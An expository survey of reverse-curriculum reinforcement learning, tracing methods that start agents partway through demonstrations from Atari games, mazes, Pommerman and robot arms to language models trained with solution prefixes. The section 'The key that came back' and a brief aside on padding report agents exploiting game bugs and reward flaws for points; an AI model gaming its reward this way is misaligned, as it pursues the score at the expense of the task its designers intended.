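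Salimans and Chen measured the saving in learning time on a "cliff walk" of $N$ positions, which is like the earlier task with 20 two-way choices and no room for error. Learning time grew exponentially with $N$ when episodes began at the first position, and with the square of $N$ when they began at positions from a demonstration. The blog post had claimed linear growth for starts from a demonstration. The linear and quadratic figures can both be right, because the number of episodes grows linearly and the number of actions grows roughly with the square of $N$. With 20 positions, the agent needs about 40 episodes, as calculated earlier, which contain about 230 actions. With 40 positions, it needs twice as many episodes but 860 actions, because successful episodes become longer as the start moves back.

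The method failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. An agent that starts early in a recording almost never reaches the exact states recorded later, because its actions are partly random and it plays at a different frame rate from the recording. It therefore has to handle *off-path states*, which are not in the demonstration. The agent did this well in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall, possibly because their screens are harder to interpret. Salimans and Chen also could not find settings for these two games that made the agent random enough to keep learning but steady enough to finish.

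Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was sensitive to random changes in its actions. Its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000 with *sticky actions*, a standard test in which the game repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 25% at every frame. When 1% of its actions were random, it averaged 8,400. Waiting up to 30 steps at the start made little difference.

### The key that came back

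Partway through the agent's game, a key reappeared, and the agent used it to take a different route from the demonstration. Salimans and Chen call this a feature of the game they had not known about, while the code page attributes it to "a flaw in the emulator", the program that imitates the old console.

A reverse curriculum does not prevent this. Moving the start leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and if the highest score requires exploiting a flaw, the optimal policy exploits it. The rule for moving the start also relied on the game's score, so an episode in which the agent gained points through a flaw counted as a success. The method only avoids adding new flaws, such as the badly designed extra reward that led to the circling bicycle. It does not fix flaws already in the game, such as the reappearing key.

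This case was fairly harmless, since the agent still had to play through the rest of the game. Montezuma's Revenge also has a more damaging bug, the treasure room "curse". Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge*, a page of tips for players, explains that a player who keeps pushing against the right side of the treasure room until the music stops can collect treasure there without limit but can never leave. An agent trained on score can keep earning points there without getting any further, like the bicycle going in a circle. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that its exploration program, also called Go-Explore, found this bug by itself.

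DeepMind (2020) attributes behaviour of this kind to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. On this view, the remedy is to correct the game or the reward. A different demonstration might make the agent less likely to find the treasure room bug, but an agent that found it would still have an incentive to use it.

### Backplay in mazes

Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) independently developed nearly the same method in *Backplay*. Backplay needs only the states of a demonstration, not the actions or scores. It samples starting states uniformly from a window of the demonstration and moves the window towards the beginning on a schedule fixed in advance.

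The first test used 100 mazes of 24 by 24 cells, each with 120 randomly placed walls. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.03 for every step, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps. A path-finding program supplied one demonstration per maze, which was either a shortest path or a path 5 or 10 steps longer. The window of starting points first covered the last four steps of the demonstration and then moved back in stages. After 1,750 epochs, every episode began at the real start.

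The Backplay paper compares its method with standard training from the real start, with training from starts drawn uniformly from the whole demonstration, and with the random-walk curriculum of Florensa and colleagues. Standard training solved no mazes. The table shows the share of mazes in which the other agents came within five steps of the shortest path after 2,000 epochs.

| Demonstrations for this set of mazes | Backplay | Uniform starts | Random walks from the goal |
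|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 51% |
| 5 steps too long | 94% | 98% | 77% |
| 10 steps too long | 99% | 98% | 69% |

As with the Rubik's Cube, starting along the demonstration mattered much more than moving the starts in order, which mainly saved time. With shortest-path demonstrations, Backplay had a very high success rate by epoch 1,800, while uniform starts took until about epoch 3,000. These counts include the time spent on easy starts. At 102,400 steps per epoch, the difference is about 120 million steps. With the longest demonstrations, uniform starts kept up with Backplay much better.

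The comparison with random walks is less conclusive because Resnick and colleagues used the settings that Florensa and colleagues had chosen for robots, and those settings may not suit a maze.

Backplay's agents improved on poor demonstrations. When the demonstrations were 10 steps too long, the agents found a shortest path in 54% of the mazes and came within five steps of one in 99%. An agent trained to imitate the same demonstrations copied them perfectly, but Resnick and colleagues could not improve it by training it further on the reward. With shortest-path demonstrations, Backplay's agents found a shortest path in only 31% of the mazes. Differences in maze difficulty may explain this gap. All the demonstrations had the same length, so the mazes with wasteful demonstrations had shorter solutions and were probably easier.

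None of the methods produced an agent that could solve mazes it had not trained on. Resnick and colleagues thought 100 mazes were too few.

### Pommerman

Pommerman is a four-player game on an 11 by 11 board. The players begin walled in, though they can destroy some of the walls with bombs, and the last player alive wins. The agent received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 otherwise, and a game could last 800 steps. Its three opponents were copies of the program that had won a Pommerman competition in June 2018, and the demonstrations came from games between copies of that program.

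In Pommerman, a bomb kills any player within range, including the one who laid it. An untrained agent that lays bombs therefore often kills itself, and agents given standard training learned to stop using them. Avoiding bombs keeps an agent alive longer but makes it hard to break out of its corner or win. An agent that starts near the end of a game somebody else won can be rewarded for winning before it has learned to handle the opening.

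When the agent started from the winner's side of the recorded games, Backplay learned to beat its opponents, even when the recordings covered 100 different maps. Standard training and uniform starts did badly, and in the clearest comparison they learned nothing significant. On ten unseen maps, the Backplay agent won 416 of 1,000 games, with win rates between 18% and 85% on individual maps. Four copies of the competition program playing each other would each win only about 20% of games, because some games are ties. The Backplay agent also learned to "throw" bombs, which no earlier competitor had done, including the program that supplied the demonstrations.

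Resnick and colleagues also put the agent in the place of the runner-up, a player who went on to lose. The agent still learned to win with Backplay, though the results varied more between runs. A demonstration therefore doesn't have to end in success, as long as the task can still be completed from the states it passes through.

The experiments included a simple shaped reward of 0.1 for each power-up the agent collected. Even with this bonus, standard training and uniform starts did much worse than Backplay. Rewarding power-ups does little to teach an agent to survive its own bombs, so this result is weak evidence about better-designed shaped rewards.

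### When a demonstration doesn't help

A mathematical argument by Resnick and colleagues helps explain why order mattered more in Pommerman than in the mazes. Imagine an agent on a map whose farthest points are $M$ steps apart. Each of its moves brings it closer to the goal with probability $\alpha$, and the start moves back $m$ steps at a time. Ignoring constant factors, they estimate the experience needed as

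$$\frac{M^2}{m}\,\alpha^{-m} \;\text{ with Backplay, and at least }\; M\,\alpha^{-M/2} \;\text{ with standard training.}$$

The exponent contains the size of one shift with Backplay, but the size of the whole map with standard training. Uniform starts need an estimated $M$ times as much experience as Backplay with $m = 1$, so the order of starts should matter more in longer tasks.

The size of each shift also matters. If $\alpha$ is a quarter, moving the start back five steps at a time takes about 50 times as much experience as one step at a time. In the paper's experiments, Backplay did badly when the window moved too quickly, but moving it too slowly only made training take longer.

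Standard training does not need exponentially many steps on every map, however, since random movement crosses a plain corridor in about $M^2$ steps. It needs exponentially many only where random movement leads away from the goal more often than towards it, as in a maze with many wrong turnings.

Resnick and colleagues expect Backplay to work poorly in two situations. If the demonstration takes a long detour, the agent spends its early training on the detour, while an agent that always begins at the real start is more likely to find a shortcut by chance. And if the real start varies widely, one demonstration covers little of the task. Their example is a tree-shaped maze with the goal at the root and starts at randomly chosen branch tips. A demonstration from the left half of the tree never enters the right half, so it doesn't help an agent that starts in the right half.

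Srinivasan and colleagues measured the limits of this benefit. They gave an agent in BabyAI 1,000 demonstrations for each level and moved its starting points back one step at a time. The table shows how many million frames the agent needed to reach a 99% success rate, or 95% on the two levels with the longest demonstrations. The counts include frames spent on easy starts.

| Level | Average demonstration, in steps | PPO alone | With the curriculum |
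|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 6 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| PutNextLocal | 13 | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| UnlockPickup | 20 | not solved | 1.5 |
| UnlockPickupDist | 27 | not solved | 36.6 |
| GoTo | 53 | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Pickup | 54 | 76.2 | not solved |

On the easiest level, the agent learns quickly without help. UnlockPickup requires the agent to unlock a door and pick something up, a specific sequence of actions that random play seldom produces. The agent failed at this level without the curriculum and learned it quickly with it. The GoTo level is set in a larger maze of rooms. Its longest demonstration has 208 steps, so the agent reached the end of the curriculum very late. Merging neighbouring stages hardly helped, and Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that each merged stage contained too many different situations.

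Researchers also disagree about when to move the starting point. Salimans and Chen found it crucial to move it according to the agent's performance, and report that fixed schedules did not give good results on difficult games. Resnick and colleagues found that waiting for a set success rate worked but was slower than a fixed schedule. Both may be right about their own tasks, since Salimans and Chen had to work through a single 15-minute recording and Resnick and colleagues had much shorter games.

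### Making fragile action sequences reliable

A program can supply the demonstration instead of a person. In *First return, then explore* (2020; published in *Nature* in 2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues used a program to find successful attempts, then trained an agent from starting points that moved backwards along them.

The Go-Explore program keeps an archive of the game states it has reached, along with the best sequence of actions leading to each. It repeatedly picks a promising state, restores the game to it, takes random actions from there and adds any new kinds of state to the archive. Because it restores a state before exploring further, it doesn't have to reach that state again by chance.

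This search produces a list of button presses rather than a policy, and the list works only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time. With sticky actions, it soon fails. If a sequence contains 20 moments when the player must switch buttons on exactly the right frame, and each switch has a 25% chance of coming late, the chance that all 20 are on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

Ecoffet and colleagues therefore added a second phase, *robustification*, which uses a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method. The agent starts near the end of a discovered sequence and the starting point moves backwards, but the game includes sticky actions throughout training, whereas Salimans and Chen used them only in the test. Sticky actions repeatedly knock the agent off the recorded path, so it has to learn to continue from wherever it ends up.

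They applied this second phase to 11 difficult Atari games, and the resulting agents scored above the human average in all of them, including Gravitar and Pitfall, on which Salimans and Chen had failed. In seven games, the trained agent scored higher than the sequences it had learned from. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the score rose from 24,758 to 43,791. In three games it scored lower, most clearly in Gravitar, where it fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

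The final agents averaged 1.7 million points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million, when the search used extra information about the player's position, room and keys. This average is not directly comparable with the 74,500 points scored by Salimans and Chen's agent, which had a human demonstration but not this extra information.

The number of demonstrations also mattered. *Go-Explore*, the earlier version of the work, shows that robustification in Montezuma's Revenge failed with one demonstration but succeeded with ten. With several demonstrations, the agent has more places to practise from and can follow the best demonstration while still learning from the others.

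The same two phases worked for a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO found no rewards in a billion frames. After robustification, the arm succeeded in 99% of trials.

Both phases rely on resets in these experiments. Soon after the first announcement, Irpan (2018) objected that the search needs a game that is fully deterministic or can be started in any state, and that the backward training needs such resets too. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that researchers train most robots in simulators, which can be reset. They also built a version that learns a policy for returning to earlier states, so its search doesn't depend on restoring them.

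### From a few demonstrations to every starting position

An Atari game always begins in the same way, but the object a robot has to pick up may be anywhere on the table. With five demonstrations, a reverse curriculum produces a policy that works from their five starting positions and others close to them. Training then doesn't cover all the states where real episodes can begin, and covering them was one of the conditions for the learned policy to be optimal on the real task.

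*Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency* (Tao, Shukla and colleagues, 2024) added a second stage to deal with this. The method, RFCL, first moves the start backwards along each demonstration separately. The start moves earlier after the agent has succeeded from it several times in a row. A demonstration whose start is at step 80 of 100 gets twice as many episodes as one at step 40, because its start has further to move back.

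They also shortened the episodes. If a demonstration has $T$ steps and the agent starts at step $t$, it gets

$$1 + \frac{T-t}{\phi}$$

steps to finish, where a larger $\phi$ suits slow demonstrations such as those by people. With $\phi = 2$ and 10 steps of the demonstration left, the agent has six steps. This avoids spending hundreds of steps on an attempt that has already gone wrong.

In the forward stage, the program draws a large set of real starting positions, adds the first states of the demonstrations, and ranks them all by the agent's recent results. Positions from which the agent sometimes succeeds come first, then those from which it always fails, then those from which it succeeds reliably. Positions the agent has not tried recently also get some priority, because their rankings may be out of date. At first, the useful positions are mostly similar to those in the demonstrations,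 but the range widens as the agent improves.

The two stages work better together than either does alone. If training skips the reverse stage, the agent may not succeed from any real starting position, so the program has nothing to rank. If it skips the forward stage and draws real starts uniformly, most episodes begin too far from any state the agent has learned to handle. The forward stage helped most when demonstrations were scarce. It clearly improved success at picking up a cube with one demonstration, stacking cubes with five or fewer demonstrations, and inserting a peg sideways with ten or fewer.

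Tao and colleagues tested RFCL on 21 simulated manipulation tasks from three collections, with agents rewarded only for success. With five demonstrations per task and a million steps of training, RFCL had a higher average success rate than the other methods in every collection, though only slightly higher in the robot-hand collection. It was also the only method to have any success on every task. The strongest competitor, RLPD, failed completely at inserting a peg and needed 20 times as many demonstrations as RFCL to learn to pick up a cube.

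RLPD also trains on equal parts demonstrations and the agent's own experience, as RFCL does in its reverse stage. The difference in their results is therefore probably due mostly to the starts and time limits rather than the demonstrations. But RFCL needs resets to states partway through the task, which RLPD doesn't. One of RFCL's five runs on the peg task also failed.

They also measured how long the reverse stage took with different ways of choosing starts. The table gives the number of steps until the agent succeeded almost every time from the first states of five demonstrations.

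| Choice of starts | Shortened episodes | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform along the demonstrations | yes | more than 1,000,000 |
| All demonstrations moved back together | yes | 415,000 |
| Each demonstration moved back separately | no | 335,000 |
| Each demonstration moved back separately | yes | 241,000 |

Uniform starts failed within the million training steps Tao and colleagues used, but they might have caught up with more training. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, uniform starts did catch up on rod insertion, though not on a nut-and-bolt task. Zhang and colleagues did not take their starts from demonstrations, so the comparison is indirect, but Resnick and colleagues' results also varied by task, with uniform starts nearly catching up in mazes but not in Pommerman.

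## Language models started partway through a solution

Researchers can use a worked solution to a mathematics problem much as they use a recorded game. The agent is a language model, which writes its solution one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the problem plus the text so far, an action is choosing the next token, and the goal is a correct final answer. To start the model near the goal, the training program gives it most of a correct solution, called the *prefix*, and has it write the rest.

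Suppose a shop sells 12 pens a day at 3 dollars each and pays 40 dollars a week in rent, and a model has to work out how much money the shop has left after a five-day week. The worked solution has three lines: 12 × 3 = 36, 36 × 5 = 180 and 180 − 40 = 140. If the model is given the first two lines as a prefix, it only has to subtract the rent instead of working out all three steps.

A language model is much easier to reset than a robot, because putting it into a state only means adding text to its input. But starting it partway through a solution usually requires a correct solution to each training problem and a program to check final answers. The reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which avoids the step scores that other models learned to exploit by padding.

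### Cutting up the solutions

In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Xi, Chen and colleagues tried this mainly on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They began with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to reproduce the worked solutions, and then switched to reinforcement learning with PPO. They cut each solution at its line breaks, or at even intervals if it had none, which usually gave five or six starting points.

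In their first version, training moved through these starting points in stages, from the longest prefixes to none. Accuracy fell sharply whenever the stage changed. Xi and colleagues suspected that the model overfitted to the simple patterns of the early stages, so their final method, R3, mixes all the starting points throughout training. Average accuracy over eight tests of mathematics, logic, reading and inference was 60.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 61.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 62.8% with staged starts and 65.6% with mixed starts. Each figure is the best result from training, so the 1.3-point gap between staged starts and ordinary reinforcement learning may mean little.

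Removing the shortest prefixes, which start the model farthest from the answer, reduced accuracy the most, while removing the longest ones hardly reduced it.

On mathematics problems, R3 also relied on a small extra reward for any answer that was a number, even a wrong one. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, R3 scored 44.6% without this reward, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning at 44.7%. It scored 50.5% with an extra reward of 0.2 but only 45.4% with 0.3, perhaps because the model settled for writing any number. On this test, starting partway through a solution gave an advantage only when combined with a well-chosen extra reward.

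### Adjusting the help for each problem

R3 cuts every solution into about the same number of pieces, however hard the problem is. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, short for adaptive backtracking, which instead adjusts the length of the prefix for each problem according to how well the model is doing on it.

AdaBack uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem. As with the robot arm, the model learns nothing if every attempt in the group fails.

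For each problem, the program keeps a lower limit $\rho_{\min}$ and an upper limit $\rho_{\max}$ on the share of the solution it reveals. They begin at 0 and 1. It draws a share $\rho$ at random between the limits, reveals that much of the solution and calculates the average reward $r$ of the model's answers. It then compares $r$ with a threshold $\tau$, which was 0.5 in the main experiments:

$$\begin{aligned} r < \tau: &\quad \rho_{\min} \leftarrow \rho \\ r \ge \tau: &\quad \rho_{\max} \leftarrow \rho, \quad \rho_{\min} \leftarrow 0 \end{aligned}$$

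Suppose the program reveals 60% of a solution and the model gets three of eight answers right. The average is 0.375, so next time the program reveals between 60% and 100%. If it then reveals 80% and the model gets six of eight right, it next reveals between 0 and 80%. As the rule is written, the upper limit never goes up again, so after a lucky success with 20% of the solution, the program will never reveal more than 20%, even if the model keeps failing.

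In 10% of cases the program reveals none of the solution. Amani and colleagues added this because training was slower without it and too many episodes differed from the test, in which the model never gets a prefix. When a problem is new to the model, the program starts from limits averaged over other problems. Amani and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less adaptive on large collections, where each problem comes up only a few times.

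Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on GSM8K.

### A task designed to need prefixes

Amani and colleagues also built an artificial task to show that prefixes can teach something that supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning cannot. The model receives a row of $L$ bits, $X_1, \dots, X_L$, and must write two bits, $Y_i$ and $Z_i$, for each of them. It can choose $Y_i$ freely, but $Z_i$ must satisfy

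$$Z_i = Z_{i-1} \oplus Y_i \oplus X_i, \qquad Z_0 = 0,$$

which makes $Z_i$ equal to 1 if an odd number of the three bits on the right are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, 0, 1, the model might choose 0, 1, 1 for the free bits, and the correct $Z$ bits are then 1, 0, 0. Nobody tells the model this rule, so it has to work out which earlier bits matter.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails because the reward is too rare. A model that guesses gets all $L$ of the $Z$ bits right with probability $2^{-L}$, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits.

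Supervised fine-tuning fails for a different reason. Given only one or two of the three relevant bits, $Z_i$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a learner that has found two of them predicts no better than one that has found none. In a standard theoretical model of learning, the number of examples needed to find three such bits grows at least as fast as the square of $L$, while the number needed to find two is roughly proportional to $L$.

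A prefix helps with both problems. If the program reveals everything except the last pair of bits, a guess is right half the time. From the same prefix, the model sometimes earns the reward with $Y_L = 0$ and sometimes with $Y_L = 1$, and the correct $Z_L$ depends on $Y_L$. The model can learn from this that $Y_L$ matters, so it only has to find the other two bits. A worked solution contains only one of the two valid endings, so the model never sees this comparison in supervised fine-tuning. After the model has learned the last pair, the program can shorten the prefix by one pair and repeat.

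In the experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 1,024 examples with 16 input bits each. After supervised fine-tuning, ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at a reward of 0.1, which the model received just for writing the right number of bits. AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations. R3 reached a reward of about 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

The difference between the methods depends on the number of examples, since supervised fine-tuning could learn the rule from enough of them. The theory describes only how the required number grows with $L$, so the evidence that 1,024 examples are too few for 16 bits comes from the experiment. R3's partial success also shows that any supply of prefixes overcomes the rarity of the reward, and that adapting their length mainly saves time. In the earlier calculation with 20 choices in a row, ordering the starts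 similarly saved a factor of about ten.

Rewarding each correct $Z$ bit would also make rewards less rare, and a program that can check the whole answer can also check each bit. The experiment did not include such a reward, so it doesn't show that prefixes are better than denser rewards.

### Results on mathematics problems

Amani and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH and DeepScaleR, three collections of mathematics problems listed here from easiest to hardest. They also made two variants of GSM8K, one with all numbers in base 7 and another that combines two problems into a single problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved without a prefix.

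| Problems | Model size | Ordinary RL | AdaBack | Fine-tuning, then ordinary RL | Fine-tuning, then AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1B | 7.9 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 43.2 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 63.7 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| MATH | 1B | 6.4 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| MATH | 3B | 15.0 | 19.1 | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 1B | 6.8 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 3B | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| GSM8K in base 7 | 1B | 4.8 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 24.5 |
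| GSM8K in base 7 | 3B | 4.9 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| GSM8K in pairs | 1B | 0.0 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| GSM8K in pairs | 3B | 0.0 | 49.2 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

The most striking result is on paired problems, where ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress and AdaBack brought the larger model to 49.2%. But AdaBack used worked solutions that ordinary reinforcement learning didn't have. With fine-tuning on those solutions first, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 42.7%. The last two columns compare the methods more fairly, because both use the same solutions. AdaBack did better in eight of the ten cases, by 2 to 10 percentage points, and slightly worse in the other two.

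AdaBack and R3 performed similarly on these problems. With the smaller model, R3 scored 41.5% on GSM8K to AdaBack's 39.2%, and 6.6% on DeepScaleR to AdaBack's 9.0%. With the larger model, their scores were within about a percentage point of each other on all three standard collections. GSM8K solutions have one step per line, which suits R3's cuts. The harder collections have long formulas and irregular layouts, so R3's cuts often fall in awkward places.

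AdaBack gave no benefit when the problems were already easy for the model. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved nearly all its MATH training problems within a few hundred iterations under either method. Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters behaved similarly on GSM8K.

### An earlier experiment found no gain

These results seem to contradict an earlier experiment in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which Havrilla, Du and colleagues also moved the start backwards. They used a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. Whenever the model solved a problem from its prefix, they removed the prefix's last step for the next attempt. This did no better than ordinary PPO. Amani and colleagues dispute the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more likely to give answers it could already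 give, and they cite this result as support for that view.

Both methods adjust the prefix separately for each problem, so that cannot explain the different outcomes. But AdaBack adjusts it differently. It uses the average of several answers, can lengthen the prefix again up to a limit, and regularly gives the model a problem with no prefix.

The difficulty of the problems probably matters more. Havrilla and colleagues suspected that their fine-tuned model explored too little for the starting point to make a difference, and they expected better results on harder problems with more steps. AdaBack's results roughly match that prediction. Its largest gain over fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning came on the unfamiliar base-7 problems, and on ordinary GSM8K it made the larger fine-tuned model slightly worse.

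R3's result is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiment, because Xi and colleagues used the same Llama 2 size, problems and learning algorithm. Even their staged version beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 3 points on GSM8K. The extra reward for numerical answers may account for some of this, since R3 had no advantage on GSM8K without that reward.

Researchers disagree about whether any of these methods gives a model new abilities. One test lets the model answer each problem $k$ times and counts the problem as solved if at least one answer is correct. If training only makes existing answers more frequent, its advantage should shrink as $k$ grows, because a model that rarely gives the right answer will still give it eventually. On GSM8K, the smaller AdaBack model kept a clear lead over a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning even at high $k$. That suggests AdaBack models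 can find solutions that the other models cannot. However, ordinary reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied, so part of the lead may come from AdaBack reducing variety less. A comparison with the model before any reinforcement learning would be a stricter test.

### Easier problems and denser rewards

A curriculum can also consist of easier problems, which the model solves from beginning to end. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, give the example of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to make a target number. The model only needs arithmetic when there are two numbers to combine, but with six it also has to judge how close it is to the target and abandon attempts that aren't working.

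Their method divides problems into four levels, from trivial to hard. Where there is no natural measure of difficulty, they have a model answer each problem 20 times and use its error rate. If the levels are numbered $k = 1$ to $K$, one of their schedules chooses level $k$ at step $t$ of $T$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x_t - (k-1))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}(K-1).$$

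With $\sigma = \beta = 0.5$, $x_t$ is 1.5 a quarter of the way through training, so almost all the problems come from the two middle levels and fewer than 1% are trivial. Parashar and colleagues move on from trivial problems this quickly because models that spent too long on them learned to give short answers without reasoning. They report that their models solved problems the original models could not, even when both had many attempts.

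This approach needs no worked solutions, and the model always practises solving problems from the beginning. But the approach needs easier problems that use the same skills, which may not exist for an unusual problem. Parashar and colleagues prefer easier problems to rewards for intermediate steps because someone has to design those rewards separately for each kind of task.

Havrilla and colleagues also tested denser rewards on the GSM8K problems they used to test backward starts. They trained a second model to estimate whether a solution was correct and used its estimates as extra rewards. The language model then needed fewer samples to improve, but its final accuracy was no higher, and rewards for intermediate steps lowered it slightly. Backward starts had no clear benefit. However, both methods are most needed on problems where every attempt fails, and GSM8K does not test those.

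### Learning to finish without learning to begin

A model that always receives the opening of a solution may learn to finish solutions without learning to begin them. The argument that moving the start preserves the optimal policy doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when training includes the real start, which here is the problem without any of its solution. R3 and AdaBack both include that start in training.

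*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained a model only on problems with a prefix. The model would rarely have written these prefixes itself, and their length varied within a fixed range in each experiment. The researchers then tested the model with prefixes of every length, including none. Accuracy improved first with prefixes shorter than those in training, and eventually with no prefix. This took longer when training used only very long prefixes, but accuracy on problems without a prefix had still measurably improved after 800 training steps.

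A learner like the soccer robot, which keeps a separate value for every state, cannot improve in states it never visits. But a language model uses the same network to write every part of a solution, so practicing algebra in the second half can also improve its algebra in the first.

Training with prefixes can make a model more accurate when it works without one, even if its openings don't improve. Suppose a model writes a good opening 5% of the time, finishes correctly from a good opening 20% of the time, and always fails from a bad one. Then 1% of its attempts succeed. If training raises its success rate from good openings to 80% but leaves its openings unchanged, 4% succeed. To separate better openings from better finishing, researchers could collect openings from the model before and after training and have the same model finish both sets.

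Once a model gets better at finishing solutions, it can learn openings more easily. In this example, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts at a problem without a prefix rises from about 8% to 28%. The model therefore gets a learning signal more often, which can teach it which openings work. This may be why including a small share of problems without a prefix helped AdaBack.

### The cost of practising only endings

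Training on the endings of solutions can save a lot of computing time. A language model processes a prefix much faster than it generates the same number of tokens, so the time an episode takes depends mostly on how many tokens are left to generate.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RPO*, used this method to speed up training on mathematics problems. Their program stores one of the model's own answers to each problem, so they did not need solutions written by people. In each round, the program deletes a random amount from the end of the stored answer and has the model write six new endings. It then replaces the stored answer with one of the resulting answers, chosen partly by its reward.

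With at most 800 tokens deleted, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 8.4 hours instead of 77.3, and training a 7-billion-parameter model took 23.5 hours instead of 84.5. Preparing the stored answers added about 20 minutes.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six benchmarks. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO. Before this training, the smaller model scored 43.4% and the larger one 65.6%.

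| Model and algorithm | Whole solutions | Endings only | Whole solutions, length reward | Endings only, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 49.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 51.7 |
| 1.5B, DAPO | 51.2 | 50.9 | 50.2 | 52.7 |
| 7B, GRPO | 65.6 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| 7B, DAPO | 65.7 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 66.5 |

In these tests, the program deleted at most half the length of the shortest answer in a group, so the model got little or no practice writing openings. With the ordinary reward, models trained on endings scored 0.3 to 2 points lower than models trained on whole solutions in all four comparisons. With GRPO, the smaller model still gained most of what it gained from whole solutions, but the larger one ended up below its original score.

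Yi and colleagues recover the loss with a reward that favours shorter correct answers. They introduced it because answers with the same prefix tend to be alike, and when all are correct the model learns nothing from their differences. With this reward, training on endings did better than training on whole solutions did under either reward. But the reward also changes what the model learns to do. As printed, the formula gives 0.5 to correct answers of above-average length, and also to wrong answers whose original reward is 0.

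The accuracy tests and the timings used different limits on how much the program could delete, so the highest accuracies don't necessarily go with the largest savings. The program also takes its prefixes from the model's own correct solutions, so it has none to use for a problem the model has never solved.

### Training only the opening

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, instead trained only the opening. To measure how much an opening matters, they first collected correct and incorrect solutions by the same models to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from a set of science questions. They kept the first 15% of each solution and had the original model finish it eight times. Openings from correct solutions raised accuracy by up to 20.2 points compared with starting from scratch, while those from incorrect solutions lowered it by up to 27.5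 points. Adding words such as "wait" or "however" after an incorrect solution's opening recovered at most 9.2 points.

In a training method called PPPO, the model writes eight solutions to a problem, then takes the opening of each and finishes it eight more times. The reward for an opening is the number of correct answers among these eight and the original solution, so it ranges from 0 to 9. The algorithm changes the probabilities of only the tokens in the opening. The opening is at first 15% of each solution and grows by 5 percentage points whenever accuracy stops improving, up to 35%.

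Sun and colleagues report average accuracy up to 14.6 points higher than other reinforcement-learning methods, while training on about 26% as many tokens. That percentage doesn't measure how much text the model writes, because it still has to finish every solution before the opening can be judged. In RPO, by contrast, the saving comes from the model writing less.

PPPO's success makes the worry about prefixes more serious, since a prefix replaces the part of the solution that PPPO trains. But PPPO cannot learn from a problem the model never solves, because every opening then gets a reward of 0. For such problems, a prefix from a correct solution can provide the first successes, and PPPO can train the openings only after the model has begun to succeed without the prefix.

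### Recovering from a bad opening

Prefixes from correct solutions also never give the model a bad opening to continue. When it works without a prefix, it has to continue from whatever it has written, including its mistakes. Those mistakes put it in off-path states, like the ones that caused trouble for the Atari agents.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, cut incorrect solutions off at different points and had the models continue them. For most of these solutions, continuing from just the first 20% was substantially less accurate than starting afresh, and accuracy fell further as the incorrect prefix got longer.

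They therefore train models on prefixes from their own attempts, good and bad, and let them abandon an attempt and start again. A correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. The reward for restarting is an estimate of the chance of success from a new attempt:

$$P(\text{correct})\,\frac{1 - P(\text{restart})^R}{1 - P(\text{restart})}.$$

The program estimates the probabilities from the model's continuations of other prefixes for the same problem, and $R$ is the number of restarts allowed. If 40% of those continuations are correct, 25% end in a restart, and $R = 2$, the reward for restarting is $0.4 \times (1 + 0.25) = 0.5$. The model then does better by continuing if its chance of success from the current text is above 50%, and by restarting if it is below. Because the reward for restarting is only an estimate of the reward from a new attempt, it gives the model no reason to restart a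 promising solution.

The models restarted in about 0.5% of cases before training and in more than 30% afterwards. Wang and colleagues report that this training gave higher accuracy than DAPO for the same number of tokens generated during training. However, each restart adds tokens when the model is in use.

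## Language-model agents for web shopping and household tasks

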